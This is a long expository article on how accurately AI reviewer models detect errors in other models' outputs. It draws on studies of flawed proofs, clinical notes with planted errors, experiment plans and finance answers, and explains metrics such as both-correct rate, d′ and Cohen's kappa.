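If a reviewer finds the real error in 50% of flawed solutions (r) and rejects 40% of all other solutions anyway (f), it rejects 70% of flawed solutions, but in 20 of those 70 points it hasn't found the error. It also rejects 40% of correct solutions, so a test containing only flawed solutions would make it look much better than it is. Checking whether its explanations identify the real error measures r directly.

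Most collections cannot be used to check whether a reviewer found the actual error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) notes that its main proof datasets do not mark where the errors are, so it used another set with 140 faulty proofs, in which GPT-5 Mini had annotated the errors. With tuned prompts, about 85% of the errors that reviewers detected matched the annotations. This is encouraging, although the annotator was also a model and may have missed errors or marked them in the wrong place.

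Models can also reach right answers through bad reasoning when they solve problems themselves. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. By its measure of reasoning quality, between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The average share was highest on HotpotQA, a test that depends heavily on factual knowledge, at 68%, compared with 55% on school arithmetic. If reviewers behave similarly, their verdicts may be least informative in fields where they lack knowledge.

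### Comparing models with experts

Almost every model was better than the clinician at judging solutions to the medical exam questions and at identifying their flaws. The best model identified 80% of the flaws that the dataset's annotators had described, compared with 34% for the clinician.

However, this was one clinician working alone, while the "right" labels came from several. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a group might have scored higher. The surgery test suggests that it would. There, the human score came from a majority vote of three clinicians, which roughly equaled the best model. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If three clinicians are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

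3p² − 2p³

For p = 80%, this gives about 90%. The two medical tests use different questions and formats, so voting may not explain the whole difference.

MedQA was public years before these models were released, so they may also have had an advantage on the exam questions. A model trained on a question and its answer can reject a wrong solution because the final answer doesn't match. Knowing the answer would not help it explain the faulty reasoning, though, so the models' lead in naming flaws is harder to dismiss. The result does show that asking a single specialist to check a model's work can be a weak safeguard.

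Recchia and colleagues had no human scores for mathematics and science, so they gave o3 the correct solution along with the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the annotation in 79% of science cases and 91% of mathematics cases. The best scores without the correct solution were 69% and 87%, so the models were missing some errors that o3 could find with it. But even with both solutions, o3 disagreed with the annotation in about one science case in five. Some of those are probably mistakes by o3, and others may be disputes about where the reasoning first goes wrong.

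The law results are the least certain because they rest on only 40 solutions. The best model named more flaws than the expert (82% against 59%), but GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly. Generally strong models did not do equally well in every field. For example, o3-mini did well at naming flaws in science.

### What Lojban suggests about thinly documented fields

When Recchia and colleagues first released their results in March 2025, every model they had tested fell well below the Lojban expert. The later version, published at the AAAI-26 conference, added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Only o3 matched the expert, and the other models were still significantly worse.

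One likely reason is that models were trained on little text about Lojban. Far more text exists about surgery or contract law, so a general-purpose model has more chances to learn what is true in those fields. If this is the cause, reviewer models should also do poorly on other subjects that few people write about, such as a company's internal engineering rules or the law of a very small country.

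But Lojban is also unusual because its grammar follows explicit rules, so finding an error may take careful reasoning as well as knowledge. That could explain the success of o3, which reasons at length before answering. The smaller o3-mini also reasons this way but still performed below the expert, so reasoning alone was not enough. The full-size model may have had more knowledge of Lojban, reasoned better about it, or both.

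The gap may also reflect how much the experts agree with each other. In a language with explicit rules, two experts should usually agree on whether a sentence is right. Clinicians have more room to disagree, and when they do, a single clinician will score poorly against the group's labels even if many of the disputed judgments are reasonable. So a field can have a high expert score without being especially hard for models. The best model named a larger share of flaws in Lojban (87%) than in surgery or law (82% in both).

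A smaller problem is that the expert and the models judged different sets of Lojban sentences. The expert judged 181, of which 46% were correct, while the models judged 1,047, of which 38% were correct. F1 rises with the share of correct sentences when these are the positive class. A reviewer that judged 92% of both the correct and the incorrect sentences accurately would score about 0.91 on the expert's set and 0.90 on the models' set. This accounts for much of the remaining difference between o3 and the expert, but not for the larger gaps between the expert and the other models.

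For these reasons, Lojban is only suggestive evidence that reviewers do badly in obscure fields. Davidson and colleagues' tests on sports scores and stock prices are more convincing because they compared results at different levels of coverage while keeping the type of question the same.

### Bad reasoning behind a correct verdict

The hardest test in the collection uses the arguments about computer programs. For each program, a model wrote one argument that the program was correct and another that it was wrong, so one of the two always had the right conclusion. The published counts imply that 314 of the 633 arguments with the right conclusion had faulty reasoning. For example, the model might correctly argue that a program fails but attribute the failure to a line that works.

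Reviewers found these errors much harder to explain than errors in arguments for the wrong verdict:

| Type of faulty argument | Best model | Expert programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict on the program | 77% | 60% |
| Right verdict on the program | 40% | 26% |

A reviewer who recognizes that a conclusion is wrong knows that at least one step leading to it must be wrong, but has no such clue when the conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues read through common failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached correct conclusions.

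The programmers' 26% may understate how many of the arguments they understood, because Recchia and colleagues compared each explanation with only one expert's, even when several experts had written one. If an argument contains two mistakes and two programmers each describe a different one, neither gets credit. The low score therefore reflects both missed errors and disagreement about which error matters, as does the models' 40%.

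Newer models still produce right verdicts with bad explanations. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions from real software. One function in each pair had a "use-after-free" vulnerability, meaning it used memory after releasing it, and the other was the repaired version. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 60% of the functions, but its recall for the actual type of vulnerability was only 16%. It called both versions vulnerable in 44% of the pairs, so it was often right about the faulty function without distinguishing it from the repaired one.

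Two security experts read the explanations. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with claims that were fabricated or impossible to verify from the code.

One example involves a function that removes an entry from a cache, a store of recently used data. The function releases the entry's memory and then reads the entry's name for a log. The model correctly reported a use-after-free vulnerability but attributed it to an earlier step that only removed the entry from an index. It had relied on an outdated code comment, which implied that this step also released the memory. A second model, judging the explanation, relied on the same comment. An engineer who followed this report could change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

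Hu and colleagues responded by making the reviewer record its claims about each memory operation in a fixed format. Ordinary software can then check most of these claims against the code, and a model judges only those that depend on meaning. This system exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that model judges had missed in free-form explanations. It works because a claim such as "this line releases the memory" refers to something in the program. Many claims in a medical or legal explanation would be harder to check automatically.

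Recchia and colleagues also used a model to grade explanations. Its task was easier than judging from the code alone, because it was given the expert's description of the flaw. They acknowledge that it may still have scored some styles of explanation higher than others.

### Tests with newer models

The newest model in FindTheFlaws dates from May 2025, and each result comes from a single run. Later studies use different material but also test whether reviewers can find the actual flaw.

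*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewer models on entire research papers instead of short solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors that undermined a main claim in papers from a machine learning conference. Gemini planted errors in 448 papers and GPT-5 in 265, including some of the same papers, for a total of 713 test cases. Five reviewer models then listed the passages most likely to contain a serious error. The best, GPT-5, included the planted error among its first three choices in 19% of cases and among its first ten in 39%. The other four found between 20% and 35% of the errors with ten choices.

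These figures are lower than most in FindTheFlaws, probably in part because a long paper has many more places to check for errors. The papers could also contain natural errors. Xi and colleagues chose papers that had passed peer review to reduce this problem, but a reviewer that listed a natural error still got no credit for it.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with 2026 models in *Tampered ML*. They reconstructed 1,858 experiment plans from published machine learning papers and had a model plant one flaw in a copy of each. The plans were typically about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed about 2% of the text. A reviewer saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%.

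Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at about 78% to 79%. These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers had removed many pairs that other models found easy. Some of the planted changes were not clear flaws. After people with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample, the researchers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. Of the reviewed pairs that three leading models all failed, only 66% were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable judgments.

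Ebadian and colleagues also checked whether the models made correct choices for the right reasons. They looked at cases in which a model had chosen correctly in only one of the two orders, where luck seemed most likely. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the reasoning behind each correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% of these choices were based on exactly that flaw, and in nearly all the rest the model pointed to the right part of the plan.

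The researchers had two other models regrade 160 of the cases to test how much the results depended on the grader. GPT-5.2 agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient and accepted some explanations that Opus had marked as inexact.

These models were much more likely to be right for the right reason than GPT-4o was on the science questions. But they had an important advantage. The two plans differed only where the flaw was, so a reviewer could find the difference first and then think about what it meant.

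Naming the flaw also did not guarantee a sound judgment. In all of these cases, the same model had chosen the flawed plan when the order was reversed. In one comparison, the flawed plan excluded certain failures when calculating a method's win rate. The model's response described this as a red flag in one order and as a perfect solution to the problem in the other. Models also tended to favor a flawed plan when it was more detailed, followed common practice or openly disclosed the questionable step. They often recognized the relevant principle but gave it too little weight.

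Reviewers usually don't have a sound version of a plan to compare with. All the models did worse when they rated each plan separately from 0 to 100 than when they saw the two plans side by side. Claude Opus 5 was still the best, but it rated the original higher in only about 69% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

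## Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

A hospital has only one version of each clinical note, so a reviewer cannot compare two versions. To reproduce this situation, Zhang and Beheshti gave 15 language models notes that each contained one planted error, along with corrected copies. The models received one note at a time, with no indication that the notes formed pairs.

In one pair, the two notes describe the same case, but the faulty note attributes the infection to *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and the correct one attributes it to *Haemophilus influenzae*. Both bacteria commonly cause lung and ear infections, so either name reads naturally. A reviewer has to know which one fits the rest of the case, and it succeeds only if it flags the faulty note and accepts the correct one.

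This is mainly a test of medical knowledge. No specialist model made the errors, and every reviewer read the same notes, so the results cannot show how reviewers' performance changes as the generator gets stronger.

### Where the notes came from

MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with planted errors, supplied 286 English pairs. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplied another 104 in English and 100 in Chinese, and the Japanese collection MedRECT supplied 190.

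Most of the English and Chinese errors came from wrong options in medical exams. For each exam question, Ma and colleagues kept the correct answer and one wrong option, then used a language model to write one clinical note around each answer. Clinicians contributed cases for kinds of error that the exams did not cover, and two clinicians reviewed every note.

Exam questions have one best answer, so a wrong option may still be defensible when it appears alone in a note. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, report that two doctors who both reviewed 242 of the MEDEC notes agreed only 69% of the time on whether a note contained an error. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements. But their scores may also be inflated, because the exam questions are public, like the clinician-annotated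 ones in FindTheFlaws, and the models may have seen the answers in training.

### The both-correct rate

The both-correct rate counts only the pairs in which both verdicts are right. If the two verdicts are independent of each other, the expected value is

both-correct rate = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A reviewer that tosses a coin for each note detects half of the errors and accepts half of the correct notes, so it judges both notes correctly in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of pairs. A guesser that favors one verdict does worse, because flagging a share q of notes at random gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right, which is 9% when q is 90%.

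A reviewer that always answers "error" gets no pairs right, because it misjudges every correct note. Its F1 is still 2/3, as calculated earlier.

The both-correct rate cannot exceed the smaller of the detection rate and the share of correct notes the reviewer accepts. A reviewer therefore cannot raise this rate by favoring one verdict, although it can raise F1 that way.

### Most of the open models scored below 25%

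All 15 models are open-weight and have between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Zhang and Beheshti focused on such models because hospitals can download and run them without sending patient records to an outside company. Each model judged the notes under two prompts, one neutral and one with an instruction to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases. The researchers ran each prompt with and without random variation in the output and averaged the four results.

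Across the four test sets, 13 of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25%. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B, with 28.0%, and the medical model UltraMedical 70B, with 25.7%.

Zhang and Beheshti also tested one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on the MEDEC notes. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Its F1 was 0.66, slightly lower than the roughly 0.68 a reviewer would get by flagging every note. The three open models with the highest F1 on these notes had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%, so a hospital that chose its reviewer by F1 could easily pick one of the worst.

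However, a score below 25% does not mean that a model is worse than a coin. A coin decides each note afresh, while a model that reads two nearly identical notes tends to give the same verdict twice. It gets fewer pairs completely right than the coin does, but it also gets far fewer completely backwards. A simple identity connects these outcomes:

both correct − both wrong = detection rate − false alarm rate

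A coin flip would get 25% of the pairs right and 25% backwards, and its detection rate would equal its false alarm rate. The medical model MedGemma 27B got 23.1% right, and its detection rate was about 17 points higher than its false alarm rate. That gap equals the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got backwards, so it got only about 6% backwards. It distinguished the notes poorly, but clearly better than guessing.

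### What medical training changed

Five of the 15 models are medical, and each has a general-purpose counterpart of similar size from the same family. The match is inexact because the UltraMedical models build on Llama 3, while their counterparts are from the later Llama 3.1 series. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of medical and general-purpose reviewers.

The last column of the table gives d′, the measure of discrimination from the trivia experiment described earlier. It follows from the two rates:

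d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here, z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Unlike the both-correct rate, d′ is meant to stay the same when only a reviewer's willingness to flag changes. The values are approximate because they use rates averaged over all languages and prompts.

| Model | Both-correct rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
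| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | 85% | 79% | 0.24 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 23.1% | 61% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | 94% | 93% | 0.11 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 15.0% | 67% | 61% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0% | 64% | 49% | 0.38 |
| UltraMedical 70B (medical) | 25.7% | 47% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.6% | 71% | 66% | 0.15 |
| UltraMedical 8B (medical) | 20.0% | 43% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12.7% | 86% | 82% | 0.19 |
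| MediPhi 4B (medical) | 10.7% | 87% | 85% | 0.13 |

The medical model had the higher both-correct rate in four of the five pairs, but in all four it also flagged far fewer notes than its counterpart and caught fewer errors. In the fifth pair, MediPhi flagged about as many notes as Phi-4-mini and had a slightly lower both-correct rate. Much of the apparent benefit of medical training therefore seems to come from flagging fewer notes.

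A rough calculation for the largest gain supports this. If Gemma 3-27B kept its d′ of 0.24 but flagged as many notes as MedGemma 27B, it would detect about 57% of the errors and wrongly flag about 48% of the error-free notes. Its both-correct rate would then be between 17% and 20%, allowing for the models' tendency to repeat a verdict. So flagging less often could account for more than half of the rise from 10.2% to 23.1%.

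The rest suggests a real but modest gain in the ability to tell notes with errors from notes without them. With no bias toward either verdict, Gemma 3 27B would judge about 55% of notes correctly and MedGemma 27B about 59%. The gain was similar for the 70-billion-parameter pair and tiny for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. Warner and colleagues also found MedGemma 27B moderately better than Gemma 3 27B across a broad set of medical tasks, which is consistent with a small improvement in knowledge.

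Even the better values are very low. In the trivia experiment, Gemma 3 27B had a d′ of 2.57 for the most plausible wrong answers, about ten times its value here.

The comparison also depends on the prompt and the language. On the English notes from MedErrBench, Llama 3.1-70B's both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% depending on the prompt and the randomness setting, a much larger difference than between any medical model and its counterpart. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a reviewer tested in one language will behave the same way in another.

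Ma and colleagues compared medical and general-purpose models on their own set of notes and found no consistent advantage for the medical ones. Doubao-1.5, a large general-purpose model from the Chinese company ByteDance, was the most accurate on the English notes, at 77.9%. GPT-4o mini reached 66.4%, and the medical models HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and MedGemma 27B reached 57.4% and 54.3%. Doubao also led in Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1, another general-purpose model, led in Arabic. These results do not contradict the matched comparison, because Ma and colleagues did not test MedGemma's general-purpose counterpart, and the leading models are probably much larger. But they show that medical training cannot make up for a large difference in general ability.

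Some of the Arabic notes described a patient, and others only stated medical facts. Ma and colleagues compared six models on these notes, and most did better on the patient descriptions. A description includes symptoms and test results that may contradict a false statement, whereas the reviewer has to check a standalone fact from memory.

### Quoting the right sentence and misjudging it

Zhang and Beheshti asked every model to quote the passage it considered wrong before giving its verdict. This let them look more closely at pairs where a model had flagged both notes.

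On the MEDEC notes, the models quoted the sentence with the planted error in an average of 69% of these pairs, compared with 12.6% expected from picking a sentence at random. In 38% of the pairs, a model quoted the relevant sentence in both notes. In the example with the two bacteria, the model would cite *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the error in the faulty note and *Haemophilus influenzae* as the error in the corrected one.

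Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the evidence but cannot judge it. They partly acknowledge another explanation, that a model told to quote an error could pick the altered sentence without having noticed a problem. That sentence often states the diagnosis, the treatment or the cause of the disease, so it is an obvious one to quote even when nothing is wrong with it.

Pointing to the right sentence does not show that a reviewer model can identify what is wrong with it. A stricter test would also require the model to supply the correct diagnosis or drug.

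Ahmed and colleagues provide separate evidence that part of the difficulty is deciding whether a note contains an error. GPT-4.1 found the incorrect sentence in about 62% of the faulty notes when it also had to decide whether each note had an error, and in 79% when it was given only faulty notes and just had to find the sentence.

### Examples and better instructions

Examples of acceptable notes might help reviewers that flag errors too readily. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 925 MEDEC notes, 475 of which contained an error. About a third were real hospital notes from the University of Washington with errors added by annotators, and the rest came from exam questions.

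For each note, a search system found the ten most similar cases in a collection of solved examples and added them to the prompt. In a control condition, the reviewer received ten random examples instead. The detection rates below and the false alarm rates for GPT-5 can be calculated from the study's accuracy figures and its results by type of error.

| Reviewer | Examples in the prompt | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
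|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 64% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | ten random | 67% | 24% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | ten similar | 67% | 21% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | ten random | 96% | 55% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | ten similar | 95% | 48% | 74% |

Neither model caught more errors with similar examples than with random ones. The similar examples helped by reducing false alarms, probably because they showed the reviewer what an acceptable note looks like. The examples were solved cases rather than medical references, so the experiment does not show what a reviewer could do if it looked up the facts.

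With random examples, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 caught nearly all the errors and flagged more than half of the correct notes. GPT-5's behavior might suit a hospital where a doctor reads every flagged note. But if only 5% of the notes contained errors, about nine in ten of GPT-5's flags would be false, even with similar examples instead of random ones.

Even when given similar examples, GPT-4.1 caught only 61% of the management errors, such as a poor choice between observing a patient and acting at once, compared with 83% of the wrong treatments. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the need to connect information from several sentences.

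Better instructions helped more than examples. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used a language model to rewrite a reviewer's prompt based on the reviewer's mistakes and the correct answers. They repeated this many times and kept the prompts that worked best on a separate set of notes.

The task can require a lot of medical knowledge. In one note, a person has unusually high activity of the enzyme phosphoribosyl pyrophosphate synthetase, and the stated diagnosis is homocystinuria, a rare metabolic disease. The correct diagnosis is gout, because an overactive form of this enzyme makes the body produce too much uric acid. There is no other clue to the mistake in the note.

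The rewritten prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5%. Two doctors who had reviewed parts of the same collection scored 79.6% and 71.6%. On the notes based on exam questions, GPT-5 matched the better doctor, but on the real hospital notes it scored 72.9%, lower than both doctors.

The new prompt told GPT-5 to flag only clear errors and to treat acceptable alternatives as correct. It also included a few medical facts, such as which bacterium usually infects the valves on the right side of the heart. Myles and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, though GPT-5 also caught slightly fewer of the real errors.

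This seems to conflict with Zhang and Beheshti's results. Their cautious prompt raised the both-correct rate of some models, lowered that of others and left at least 13 of the 15 below 25%. But a general request for caution gives a model less information than an explanation of what counts as an error. The effect also depends on the model, since the rewritten prompts raised Qwen3-32B's score from 57.8% to 69.0% but did not improve the two smallest Qwen3 models' scores.

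These results also help estimate how well stronger models can do on the paired test. By the identity above, the both-correct rate is at least the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. GPT-5, a model from 2025, judged 81.6% of the exam-based notes correctly with the new prompt, so it must have gotten roughly 60% or more of the pairs right, well above GPT-5 mini's 42.3% on the same notes. The very low scores in the original study therefore reflect the abilities of small open models more than those of the best current ones.

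### Do model judges agree with experts?

Judging a whole answer is less clear-cut than finding a planted error, and a model's standards may differ from those of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, using GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 compared two answers to each of 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and 20 lay users each compared the same pairs of answers in one of the two fields.

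GPT-4 agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists only 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with the experts rose by 4 percentage points and its agreement with lay users fell by 4. Each field had 25 questions, so 4 points is one question.

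The written explanations help show where the judgments differed. Experts objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 had overlooked, while GPT-4 tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this happens because developers train models mostly on the preferences of lay users.

Later studies have produced mixed results that depend heavily on the task:

- *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) had GPT-4o mini mark answers to questions about patients' health records. On a sample of 79 answers, it agreed with the majority of three physicians 96.2% of the time, more often than the physicians agreed with one another.
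- *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models on five clinical tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% of the time on one task, which was as good as the agreement between physicians. On a set of diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks.
- *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) asked whether answers expressed enough uncertainty when important facts about the patient were missing. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers.

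Model judges seem to agree most with clinicians when an answer is either right or wrong. When several answers could be acceptable, clinicians also disagree more with each other. In *MedKIT* (2026), the correlation between two clinicians' scores was 0.76 on structured questions and 0.62 on open-ended recommendations, and the model judges' agreement with the clinicians was generally lower on the recommendations too.

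Reviewer models raised many false alarms on clinical notes but were lenient in the study of missing information. The wording of the task may be one reason. A model asked to find an error may be more likely to report one than a model asked to grade a fluent answer.

### Errors that medical models make themselves

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing how well models review another model's work. They collected 840 medical texts written by language models, including summaries of X-ray reports and Spanish translations of hospital records, and 12 physicians graded the risk of each text. Ten models then classified the texts as safe or unsafe. Their average F1 rose from 66% to 83% after training on examples that other models had created and checked without physicians.

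Many of these errors were still deliberate, because the researchers had told the generator to make mistakes of a chosen severity. For most tasks, the reviewer also had the original report or record, so it could compare the two texts and relied less on its own medical knowledge.

Natural errors in medical advice can look different. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Medical specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. The share of cases in which a system's advice could lead to severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system failed to recommend something important.

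Paired notes with one altered sentence do not test whether reviewers catch omissions. A reviewer can question a wrong bacterium because it appears in the text, but to notice a missing test, it has to work out independently what the advice should have included. Zhang and Beheshti point out that their method would also work for omissions if someone built a set of complete and incomplete notes.

The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. Their advantage as specialists comes from access to information, since they search medical sources before they answer. A general-purpose reviewer without those sources would have to find rare errors, most of them probably omissions, with less information than the tools had.

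No published study appears to measure how well a general-purpose model distinguishes clinical notes that differ by one sentence, or how well it catches a medically trained model's mistakes. Warner and colleagues did use general-purpose models such as GPT-5 mini to grade open-ended answers from a dozen models, two of them medical. But they wanted to rank the models that wrote the answers, so they did not measure how many errors the graders missed. The graders also usually had a reference answer, although Warner and colleagues noticed that some had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference.

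## Reviewing with and without a reference answer

In most of the experiments so far, reviewers had to rely on what they already knew. An expert can make the job easier by supplying a reference answer (a correct solution to compare with) or a marking scheme (the steps a solution needs and the points for each). If reviewers fail mainly because they lack this information, supplying it should bring their verdicts close to an expert's.

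### Finance questions with expert answers

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older public test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and the researchers collected three human grades for each of the 1,200 answers. They dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear majority verdict. Five of the six models then acted as reviewers.

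One question is to find the expense for the first nine months of a two-year telephone lease, with $3,000 due at the start and two later payments of $9,000 each. The accounting standard IFRS 16 allows companies to spread the cost of leasing low-value items evenly over the lease, so the $21,000 total comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for nine months. A reviewer that did not know this rule might accept an answer that reported only the $3,000 payment. Many of the questions combine a rule with a calculation, so the experiment tests a mixture of knowledge and ability.

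Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. If two graders each mark half the answers as correct and agree on 80% of all the answers, kappa is 0.6.

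In the main test, a reviewer saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table groups the questions by whether the reviewer had answered them correctly itself.

| Reviewer | Had answered correctly: no reference | Had answered correctly: expert reference | Had answered wrongly: no reference | Had answered wrongly: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
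| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.48 lower on questions it had gotten wrong than on those it had gotten right. With an expert reference, this difference fell to 0.09 for GPT-4o and almost disappeared for Llama. Yi's agreement improved on both kinds of question, but the difference between them stayed about the same.

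The reviewer's own answers were not a good substitute for a reference answer. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement on the questions it had gotten wrong fell from 0.30 to 0.16. It was comparing other models' answers with its own wrong ones, much as the reviewers in Zhou and colleagues' study did when they solved a problem incorrectly.

A good reference could also outweigh a large difference in ability. When the reviewers judged one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the others. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o without references were 0.46 and 0.16. The two models got different questions right, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small model could also beat GPT-4o on the same set of answers.

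The human graders also saw the expert references, which may slightly inflate the benefit. If a reference was too narrow, a grader and a reviewer using it could both reject the same valid answer, and this would count as agreement. But the questions were written to have clear answers, so this probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

Whether a reference was correct mattered more than whether a person had written it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five reviewers' average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 with no reference. An expert could therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one.

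### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

A reviewer can usually check the short final answer to a finance question against the reference, but a proof has to be right at every step. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where each proof earns between 0 and 7 points. Experts planted errors in correct solutions that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two experts independently graded all 48 resulting proofs, including a few without errors, and then agreed on a final grade for each. The test mostly measures ability, because checking these proofs depends more on careful reasoning than on specialist facts.

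One of the human-written examples uses the first problem, which is to prove that for any positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d whenever n is odd and large enough. For instance, with k = 2 and n = 7, the number is 49 and the base is 14. Since 49 = 3 × 14 + 7, the digits are 3 and 7.

The correct solution considers the digit aᵢ in position i, counting from 0 on the right, and shows that

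aᵢ = ⌊(nᵏ⁻ⁱ mod 2ⁱ⁺¹n) / 2ⁱ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod" means the remainder after division. The remainder is a positive multiple of n, so it is at least n. So if n is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), the digit is at least d + 1 in every position from 0 to k − 1.

The solution also has to show that there are no other digits. This takes one short remark, that nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ and so has at most k digits. The faulty version leaves this out. Everything it states is true, including its conclusion, but it loses 1 of the 7 points because it has not ruled out a further digit that is too small.

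A reviewer without the reference solution has to notice for itself that something is missing, while a reviewer with the solution can see the remark that the faulty proof lacks. The marking scheme helps even more, because it explicitly requires a proof to establish the number of digits to earn the last point.

### How closely models agreed with the experts

Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts, who had the reference and the scheme, had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. Each model graded every proof 16 times, and the table uses its average grade, rounded to a whole number.

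| Reviewer | With reference and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 |

With both aids, the best model came fairly close to the experts but was still less reliable. It was within one point of the final grade on 69% of the proofs, while the two experts were within one point of each other on 85%. Without the aids, no model exceeded 0.53.

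These models are older than the strongest current ones. With only 48 proofs, small differences between the models mean little. The problems and solutions were also public, like the medical exam questions, so the right-hand column may overstate how well the models would do on an unfamiliar problem. The models always received the reference and the scheme together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

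### Points for steps that depend on an error

The last three models in the table did better without help. Ospanov and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that these models often matched a proof to the marking scheme without checking whether the proof worked.

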